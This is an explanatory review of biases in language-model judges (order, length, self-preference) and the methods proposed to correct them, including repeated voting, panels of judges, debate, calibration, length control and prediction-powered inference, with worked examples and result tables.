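Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict each time it was asked the same question, but its verdict depended on the order of the answers in 14.2% of pairs. Repeating the question would add cost without changing the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was less sensitive to order but also less repeatable, so repeating the question can remove more random error from its verdicts.

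*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds a similar gap at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. Identical calls gave different verdicts on only 0.2% to 0.6% of pairs. Each pair was also judged with two prompts in both orders, giving four votes. With a Qwen judge, 909 pairs split two against two because every vote went to the same slot. Only 19 split evenly because the votes went to the first slot under one prompt and the second slot under the other. If order had no effect, the two kinds of split would be about equally common.

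Setting the temperature to 0 does not make every judge give the same verdict each time. When Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts three times, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts between runs, while GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, changed about 12%. Temperature 0 also doesn't replace voting across several runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the majority of three runs was more accurate than a typical single run, and that turning sampling off lowered accuracy in both models it tested.

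A few repeats usually give most of the benefit, because the random error is concentrated in a minority of items. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ten runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 were unanimous on 92.5% of prompts, and ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 80%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) suggests starting with three to five votes. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), three rounds of judging in both orders raised the correlation with human scores from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds did no better overall.

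A team can check in advance whether voting is worthwhile. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two calls per labelled example are enough to put limits on the gain from any number of votes. For example, a judge that is right 70% of the time may have a 70% chance of being right on every item. Two calls will then disagree on 42% of items, and a large vote will get nearly every item right. But if the judge is always right on 70% of items and always wrong on the rest, two calls will never disagree and voting will not improve accuracy.

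### Many samples in place of a larger model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested whether repeated sampling can replace a larger judge. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters and judges in four steps:

1. It writes its own principles for judging the answers to a particular question.
2. It criticises each answer against those principles and gives it a score from 1 to 10.
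3. It repeats this several times, with the answers in a different random order and usually with new principles.
4. It adds up each answer's scores.

Adding up the scores from several samples also makes finer distinctions possible. Two answers that both get an 8 in one sample might total 61 and 64 over eight.

On RewardBench, 32 samples from this model performed about as well as a single verdict from a version with 671 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which samples were sound and keep only the better ones. With that filter, eight samples were enough to beat the larger version. These are the average scores over all the benchmarks in the study:

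| Judge | One verdict, sampling off | One sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional judge on the same base model | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with the filter | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

The gain depends on the baseline. Eight samples beat one sample by 2.7 points, but they beat a single verdict with sampling off by only 0.7. For the conventional judge, eight votes were slightly worse than one verdict with sampling off. The filter made a larger difference than the extra samples did, so the results support training a judge to produce varied samples, and a second model to select among them, more than they support plain voting. The 32 calls to the smaller model may also need more computing than one call to the 671-billion-parameter model, which is a mixture of experts and uses only part of its parameters at a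 time.

Later work by Buvanesh and colleagues found that bias levels off as repeated scoring increases. When they had models choose the best of 128 of their own solutions, the models' accuracy stopped improving an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

Their study also suggests a better use for repeated calls. The judge scored solutions in random groups of four, which changed each round, instead of scoring each one alone. On maths and puzzles, this raised the best accuracy by 2 to 7 points over the strongest alternative. Seeing solutions side by side probably helps the judge identify which one is wrong. However, groups of eight increased bias on coding problems.

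### Panels of different models

A panel of judges could cancel out biases that a single judge repeats every time. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) first argued for this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel combined three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of questions with reference answers, the panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did, with kappas of 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830.

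The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper. Its three models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Verga and colleagues also expected the panel to be faster, but they did not measure its speed.

Most of that saving comes from using small models, not from combining them. Haiku alone had kappas of 0.749, 0.894 and 0.873, almost as good as the panel on two sets and slightly better on the third. GPT-4 did poorly on the first set partly because of its prompt. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's clearer advantage was fairness. On one test set, each model got its highest marks from itself, and a panel reduces this bias because its members favour different models.

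Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel provides, using this formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated, but as only one if they always fail on the same items. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers and decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no panel could exceed 2.6 votes.

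The majority vote scored 0.2 points higher than the best single judge on one test set and 2.5 to 6.5 points lower on three others, including RewardBench. Using only one judge per developer didn't help, because strong models from different developers also make many of the same errors.

A panel is still useful to a team without labels, because the team can't know which judge is best and a panel protects it from relying on a bad one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) finds that panels have less bias than the average single judge, and that adding a second judge brings the largest improvement.

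A panel can beat its best judge even when its votes are worth only a few independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations that were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel beat each of them. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. But in *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge.

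In the study by Han and Kim, the majority vote of the five current judges had a kappa of 0.267 with human votes, below the 0.302 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone. The majority vote also ranked the nine chatbots less accurately than either Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### Unanimous panels can be wrong

Kohli estimates that unanimous verdicts from nine judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time if the judges' errors were unrelated, but the actual rate was 9.1%. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), where judges predict the results of A/B tests, a panel of 16 votes was equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Requiring two such panels to be unanimous improved precision a little but produced predictions for only 21% of tests. *JuryProbe* (2026) recommends checking a panel's verdict against outside evidence when its members are likely to accept the same false claims.

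Requiring judges to agree can still filter out a bad judge's mistakes. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes showed a clear winner. GPT-6 Luna reached a firm conclusion on 14 of them and was right on 7. When they also required Haiku to agree, 7 of the 8 remaining conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs and made the same mistake, so combining them didn't improve accuracy. A team without human labels would see only that two judges agree, and couldn't tell whether requiring agreement had removed mistakes or made no difference.

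The judges on a panel can also share a bias about length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and a panel of three strong judges rate how verbose 25 models were. The panel's ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras points out that neither a panel nor a position swap can remove a bias that all the judges share.

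The gap between 0.87 and 0.44 probably exaggerates the difference between the judges and people. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 responses, and their verbosity scores had a reliability of 0.31. That low reliability lowers any correlation with their scores. Correcting for it gives 0.44 / √0.31, or about 0.79. Because the ratings measure verbosity rather than quality, they show that the judges equate verbosity with length, but not that the judges prefer longer answers.

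### Debates and meta-judges

Judges can also read each other's reasoning before the final verdict. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in *Judging with Many Minds*. In a debate, a judge gives a verdict, a critic challenges it, and the judge decides again. In the other method, a meta-judge reads verdicts from several judges, then either picks one or writes its own. To measure bias, the researchers counted how many verdicts stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, padded one of them, claimed that most people preferred one, or asked the judge to reason first.

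One round of debate made verdicts less consistent for all nine pairings of judge and critic, on all four tests and both datasets. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself about answers from MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap fell from 82.1% to 71.5%, and two more rounds barely changed it. Debate can also lower accuracy. In *SLMJury*, every debate setup scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member.

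Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure counts any changed verdict, so some of the drop may be random error. They encouraged the critic to disagree, which could easily make verdicts less stable. The fourth test is also an odd measure of bias, since a judge that reasons first may change its verdict because it has found a mistake.

Meta-judges did better. Their overall consistency was lower than a single judge's, but usually by no more than 2%, and giving them more verdicts to read reduced position bias. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini kept 85.4% of its final verdicts when the order was swapped if it had read verdicts from four models, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone.

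Debate worked better with a less biased critic. Ma and colleagues used a model they had modified internally to remove position bias. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini kept 83.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers swapped places, compared with 79.3% alone and 64.8% when it debated itself. Llama 3.3 70B benefited less, improving slightly on MT-Bench but getting worse on the other dataset. Adding the modified model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference, because the meta-judge did not favour its verdicts over the others.

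## Correcting verdicts without human labels

A statistical correction adjusts a judge's verdicts afterwards, without changing the judge. Most corrections need few or no extra calls. But the verdicts alone don't show whether a judge favors longer answers for their length or because they are better. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about quality, and it can make the verdicts worse if that assumption is wrong.

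### Predicting the verdict at equal length

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard that compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which also acts as the judge. Developers could raise a model's score just by making it write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms:

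log-odds of winning = model + length + instruction

Log-odds are another way to write a probability, where 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. The model term measures how good the model is compared with GPT-4 Turbo. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

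Suppose the model term is −0.2, and the model's answers are long enough for the length term to add 0.61. Leaving the instruction term aside, the log-odds are 0.41, a win rate of 60%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2, a win rate of 45%, so the model no longer beats the baseline.

Across 38 models, the correction raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). The correction also made the leaderboard harder to game by changing the length of answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

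That example is unusually favourable. For an older version of GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a small Llama model's corrected win rate could still vary from 23% to 29% depending on the length instructions. Some of this variation may be fair, since a more detailed answer can be more useful.

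Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to short length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length effects lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

Another weakness is that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model's answers are all much longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how that model would do at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

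*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares the corrected win rates with human judgments of three sets of GPT-4 answers:

| GPT-4's answers | Win rate, human judges | Model judge, raw | Model judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three cases, the raw win rate was closer to the human one than the corrected rate was. The comparison is slightly unfair to the correction, which estimates a result at equal length, while people judged the answers at their actual lengths. But it shows how much of a real difference in quality the correction can remove when the better answers are also longer. The paper's alternative is to compare each answer with a reference of similar length. With such references, the judge's win rates were within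 about 1.1 points of the human ones.

### Using the judge's probabilities

When a judge writes "A" or "B", it first assigns a probability to each letter. A judge that always picks the first answer may be much surer of its choice on some pairs than on others, and a correction can use that information. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, proposed a simple version for classification tasks, which divides each label's probability by its average over a batch. Here is how it would work for a judge that sees four pairs, with the first answer always labelled A:

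| Pair | Probability of A | Probability of B | A ÷ 0.75 | B ÷ 0.25 | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.27 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.80 | A |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.40 | B |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 | B |

The judge originally chose A every time. Its average probability is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so after the correction it chooses A only when A's probability is above 0.75. The correction needs no extra calls.

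The correction assumes that the better answer is about equally likely to be in either slot, which is reasonable for a large batch with random ordering. But if the data always put the better answer first, as one common way of loading RewardBench does, the correction would turn right verdicts into wrong ones. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) treats batch calibration as a way to locate a bias, not as a fix to deploy.

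An older method estimates the judge's bias by giving it empty content such as "N/A". Zhou and colleagues found that this can fail when a task involves two texts, because the model may treat two identical "N/A"s as a meaningful match.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, developed a more flexible correction for pairwise judges. It starts with three arrangements of each pair:

1. Answer 1 comes first and has the label A.
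2. Answer 1 comes second and keeps the label A.
3. Answer 1 comes second and has the label B.

A fair judge would give answer 1 the same chance of winning in all three cases. CalibraEval therefore learns a curve that corrects the raw probabilities to make the three results as consistent as possible. The curve can't reverse the order of two probabilities, and an extra term stops it from turning every probability into 50%.

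For example, a judge might give A a probability of 0.9 when answer 1 has that label, and 0.7 when answer 2 takes answer 1's label and position. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and they would if a curve mapped 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.4.

Li and colleagues measured consistency between arrangements with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. These are averages over three test sets for five of their six judges. PriDe, an earlier method, divides by an average probability, much as batch calibration does, but estimates it from rearranged pairs:

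| Judge | Uncorrected | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.374 | 0.392 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.357 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.407 | 0.440 | 0.458 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.775 | 0.785 |

CalibraEval helped every judge, though it made little difference to GPT-4o. The corrected small models were still far less consistent than an uncorrected Qwen 72B. The "N/A" method lowered average consistency for all six judges, and a prompt telling the judge to ignore order and length lowered it for five.

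CalibraEval also raised accuracy slightly, for example from 65.3% to 67.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on RewardBench. The paper's main comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts, which requires no probabilities. CalibraEval would need fewer judgments than averaging, because a team can learn the curve from a sample and then judge each new pair only once. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10% of the data gave more than 85% of the full improvement.

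### Many commercial judges hide their probabilities

These methods don't work if the provider withholds the probabilities. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the setting that requests them. On OpenAI's developer forum, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report an error message that reasoning models don't support the setting. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer obtained probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but not when also requesting output in a fixed format. A team that wants to use this kind of correction may therefore have to give up the judge's reasoning or choose an open model. Length control is less restrictive because a regression can also use plain verdicts.

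Even with an open model, the probabilities can be misleading. Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the judge's first word gives a verdict with little compute, but the judge may have been about to write something else. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three small Qwen3 judges would not have started with a verdict on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, depending on the model and the labels.

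On 924 such pairs, the forced reading changed with the order 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write out its answer. Almost all of the forced flips favoured the first slot. A correction fitted to these readings would partly correct a bias that the measurement created. Accuracy usually changed by less than a point, so a team that checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge's most likely first word is a verdict, which requires no labels and very little computing.

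### Why comparisons can't separate length from quality

Another approach is to include the bias in the model that turns verdicts into a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard choice for such rankings, gives each answer a quality score and predicts the winner from the difference. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study a version with two bias terms:

log-odds that the first answer wins = (q₁ − q₂) + c × (x₁ − x₂) + k

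Here q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the first and second answers, and x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The judge's preference for long answers is c, and its preference for the first slot is k.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders is enough to estimate *k*, the judge's preference for the first slot. Suppose a long answer L has log-odds of 1.5 of beating a short answer S when L comes first, and 0.5 when it comes second. The average, 1.0, is L's advantage regardless of order, and half the difference, 0.5, is *k*.

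Zhang and colleagues use the same principle in BayesJudge. On summaries, they estimate a position effect of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Negative values mean a preference for the second slot. On a different task, Xu and colleagues found almost no position effect for Haiku 4.5.

Swapping can't explain L's remaining advantage of 1.0, because L is the longer answer in both orders. At least three explanations fit equally well:

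| Explanation | Quality of L | Quality of S | Length bias *c* | Predicted log-odds that L wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, and the judge favours length | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L is better, and the judge is unbiased | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L is worse, and the judge strongly favours length | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All three predict that L wins 73% of the time. Adding more answers doesn't help, because you can add any number *d* to the quality of every long answer and subtract it from *c* without changing the predictions.

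- When a long answer meets a short one, its quality advantage rises by *d* and its advantage from bias falls by *d*, so the prediction stays the same.
- When two long answers meet, both qualities rise by *d* and the difference between them stays the same. The bias term is zero because their lengths match.
- When two short answers meet, nothing changes.

The team cannot distinguish the two versions using comparisons, however many it collects. The same proof applies to word counts or any other fixed feature if *d* is multiplied by the feature's value.

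Xu and colleagues confirmed this with real verdicts from four open judges. They changed *c*, let the qualities readjust and measured how much worse the model fitted the data. To four decimal places, the fit did not worsen in any of the 48 sets of answers, including sets with 6,320 comparisons.

Software can still produce an estimate of *c*, but only by adding an assumption. In the version Xu and colleagues test, the assumption is that quality is uncorrelated with length, so any part of an answer's apparent quality that rises with length counts as bias.

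Length-controlled AlpacaEval gets around the proof by giving each model one quality score across all 805 instructions, instead of a separate score for each answer. Because that score stays fixed while the length of the model's answers varies, the regression can estimate the effect of length. This assumes that, after accounting for differences between instructions, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the regression will treat some of their quality as length bias.

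### Where the correction helped and where it hurt

When length is irrelevant to quality, the correction can work well. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and randomly added empty elaboration to some of them. For five biased judges, the ranking recovered on average 61% of the five best answers without the correction and 85% with it. Swapping the order of the answers and taking a majority vote left the average at 61%.

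The correction made results worse on more natural data. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human quality scores, and its longer summaries tend to score higher. The correction lowered the share of top summaries recovered from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of prompts with seven ranked answers each, the share of the top two answers recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence of harm because GPT-4 ranked the answers and may be biased towards longer ones.

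Xu and colleagues used reference labels to fit a correction for length and formatting in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on LLMBar, then tested it on held-out pairs. On one group of adversarial pairs, the correction raised agreement with the reference labels from 0.58 to 0.86. On the ordinary pairs, agreement barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93. These results show that a correction exists, but they don't establish that a team could find it without labels.

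A correction without labels might even have shifted the results in the wrong direction. In that adversarial group, the judge chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but the longer answer was better in only 13%. Someone who saw only the verdicts would conclude that the judge slightly preferred short answers. If they assumed that length and quality were unrelated, they would adjust the results in favour of long answers.

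In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality grew, and eventually did harm. The correlation at which it became harmful ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers. No single value works as a general threshold, and a team without labels wouldn't know the correlation anyway. Correcting an unbiased judge also did harm, lowering the share of top answers recovered from 0.86 to 0.79 in one simulation.

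### Showing the same content at two lengths

One solution is to compare a short and a long version of the same content. Their quality is equal by design, so it cancels out:

log-odds that the long version wins = c + k when it comes first, and c − k when it comes second

*c* is the judge's log-odds of choosing the long version, averaged over both orders. If *c* is 1.0 for the judge in the earlier example, length explains all of L's advantage over S, and the two answers are equally good. If *c* is 0, L is better.

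Xu and colleagues tested this with four open judges. Each piece of content was a list of six statements, and the long version added an empty elaboration to each. They measured the evidence about *c* in nats, a unit for how much better one value fits the data than another:

| Pieces of content | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each version has its own quality score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
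| Both versions share one quality score | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

The verdicts are the same in both rows. The only difference is whether the model knows which versions have the same content.

This replaces the assumption about length and quality with the assumption that the long version adds and loses nothing useful, which a team can check by reading the answers. That condition is easy to meet with artificial statements but harder with real answers, where an extra example or explanation may help the reader. An estimate based on one kind of padding also may not apply to another. GPT-4o-mini, for example, always preferred empty but authoritative-sounding elaboration, yet it marked answers down for obvious filler.

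### Switching the correction on with a few anchor labels

A team can also keep the doubtful assumption and test the correction against a small set of anchor labels. It then uses the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels better than the original ranking does. This takes fewer labels than estimating the judge's error rates, because the labels only decide whether to use the correction.

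Xu and colleagues tested the check on 60 sets of answers with five judges. For each number of anchor labels, they drew 100 random samples per set, making 6,000 decisions:

| Anchor labels | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on when length was irrelevant | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Switched on when length reflected quality | 2 times | Never | Never | Never | Never |
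| Upper bound on the share of sets with such a mistake | 11.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of top answers recovered when length was irrelevant | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The check made no harmful mistakes with ten or more labels, but the true rate could still be as high as 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That interval is based on 60 sets rather than 6,000 decisions because the 100 samples from each set are not independent.

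With ten labels, the check also left the correction off in about two thirds of the cases where the correction would have been appropriate. Even with 40 labels, the ranking recovered only 76% of the top answers, compared with 85% when the correction was always on.

As worded in the paper, the rule applies the correction when the two rankings agree with the anchors equally well. Such ties should be common with only five labels, yet the correction was rarely applied, so the experiment seems to have left it off in a tie. Leaving it off is also the safer choice for anyone who wants to copy the rule.

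Xu and colleagues suggest that the labels could come from people or from a stronger judge. If the stronger judge also favours longer answers, relying on its labels could mean rejecting a helpful correction. Human labels avoid this problem only if the labellers don't reward length for its own sake.

### Adjusting for bias that several judges share

Some methods compare several judges and try to work out which part of their scores reflects quality. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each score depends on quality and on other influences that affect several judges at once, such as a shared preference for length. It separates these influences using the correlations between the judges' scores. By default, it treats the one with the strongest shared effect as quality.

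This assumption is reasonable if the judges respond mostly to quality. If a preference for length explains more of their agreement, the method could treat length as quality and strengthen the bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality when the default choice is doubtful.

CARE was tested on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 judges, each with at most 14 billion parameters. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest error reduction, 26.8%, was relative to a majority vote on one dataset. Relative to a plain average of the judges' scores on that dataset, the reduction was about 9%.

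The other six datasets involve choosing a label or the better of two answers. The better of CARE's two versions won on five of them, but a team without labels may not know which version to use. On one dataset of human preferences, one version reached 69.5% accuracy and the other 54.3%, below the 63.4% from a plain average.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the judges' consensus in place of human labels. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, which, as in chess, rise after a win and fall after a loss. UDA trains a small neural network to change the size of these rises and falls so that each judge's ratings move closer to the average of all ten. The network's inputs include how similar each answer is to the judge's own, which can help it detect self-preference.

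On 100 new prompts with human labels, UDA reduced the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. However, the plain average of the ten judges' original ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89. A team that already has verdicts from all ten would do better to average them, and UDA is more useful for correcting a single judge later.

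The consensus can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias if most of the judges share it. When they removed the comparisons with the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, well below its starting value. Without human labels, the higher agreement would have looked like an improvement.

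## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

A team that can label a few hundred outputs can correct the judge's average score without having to guess how bias and quality are related. It measures how much higher or lower the judge's average is than people's average on those outputs, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on everything else. The labelled outputs have to be a random sample of the ones being judged, but the correction works whether the judge's error comes from length, formatting or anything else.

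### Subtracting the judge's average error

Suppose a judge passes 78% of 10,000 outputs. People then label 200 more, drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 80% of those 200 and people pass 70%, so the judge is too generous by 10 points. The corrected pass rate is 78 − 10 = 68%. In general:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs − (judge's rate on the labelled outputs − people's rate on the labelled outputs)

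This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is unbiased because the gap on a random sample is, on average, the same as the gap on all outputs. That holds even for a terrible judge, although the result will then be very uncertain:

variance = (variance of the verdicts) / N + (variance of verdict minus label) / n

N is the number of unlabelled outputs and n is the number of labelled ones. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 27 of the 200 labelled outputs and wrongly failed 7. The 95% confidence interval is then 68% ± 5.6 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given 70% ± 6.4 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts narrowed the interval only a little. Judging a million outputs would barely narrow it further, because about 98% of the variance comes from the 200 labelled outputs.

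PPI can even do worse than the labels alone. If the judge had wrongly passed 40 and wrongly failed 20, the gap would still be 10 points, but the margin would grow to 7.5. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the verdicts a weight, λ:

corrected rate = people's rate on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on the labelled outputs)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels. In the original example it is about 0.64, which gives 70 + 0.64 × (78 − 80) = 68.7%, with a margin of 5.2 points. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone, though a team has to estimate that weight from the same few labels.

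### Working back from the judge's error rates

An older correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it passes) and specificity (the share of bad outputs it rejects):

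true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 95% of good outputs, rejects 60% of bad ones and passes 78% of outputs overall, the true share of good outputs is (0.78 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.38 / 0.55, or about 69%. As a check, if 69 of 100 outputs are good, the judge passes about 66 of those and about 12 of the 31 bad ones, for a total of 78.

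The denominator is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers, so this correction is less precise than PPI when both use the same random sample. For the judge in this example, with 200 random labels and 10,000 verdicts, the standard formulas give these 95% margins:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
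| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.4 points |
| PPI | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise here than one from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4% for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to be more precise, and 85.4% is enough only when the true rate is 50%. When both are 90%, it is more precise for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

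That comparison applies only to the Rogan–Gladen formula, so it is not a fair test of judges in general. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and that PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be for pass-or-fail verdicts. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

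### When old labels can be reused

Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that it can use labels from outputs with a different pass rate. Suppose a team has labelled the outputs of an old model, half of which were good. The judge from the last example would pass 67.5% of them, which is 17.5 points too many. A new model produces 80% good outputs, and the judge passes 84%, only 4 points too many. Subtracting the old 17.5-point gap from 84% gives 66.5%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the true rate, (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 80%.

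This works only if the judge is equally good at grading both models. Self-preference, or mistakes that the judge shares with one of the models, would break that assumption. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly it can go wrong. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

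| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

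In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded the true difference. The uncorrected verdicts were closer to it. The judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overestimated its lead, even with twice as many labels as the shared-label correction.

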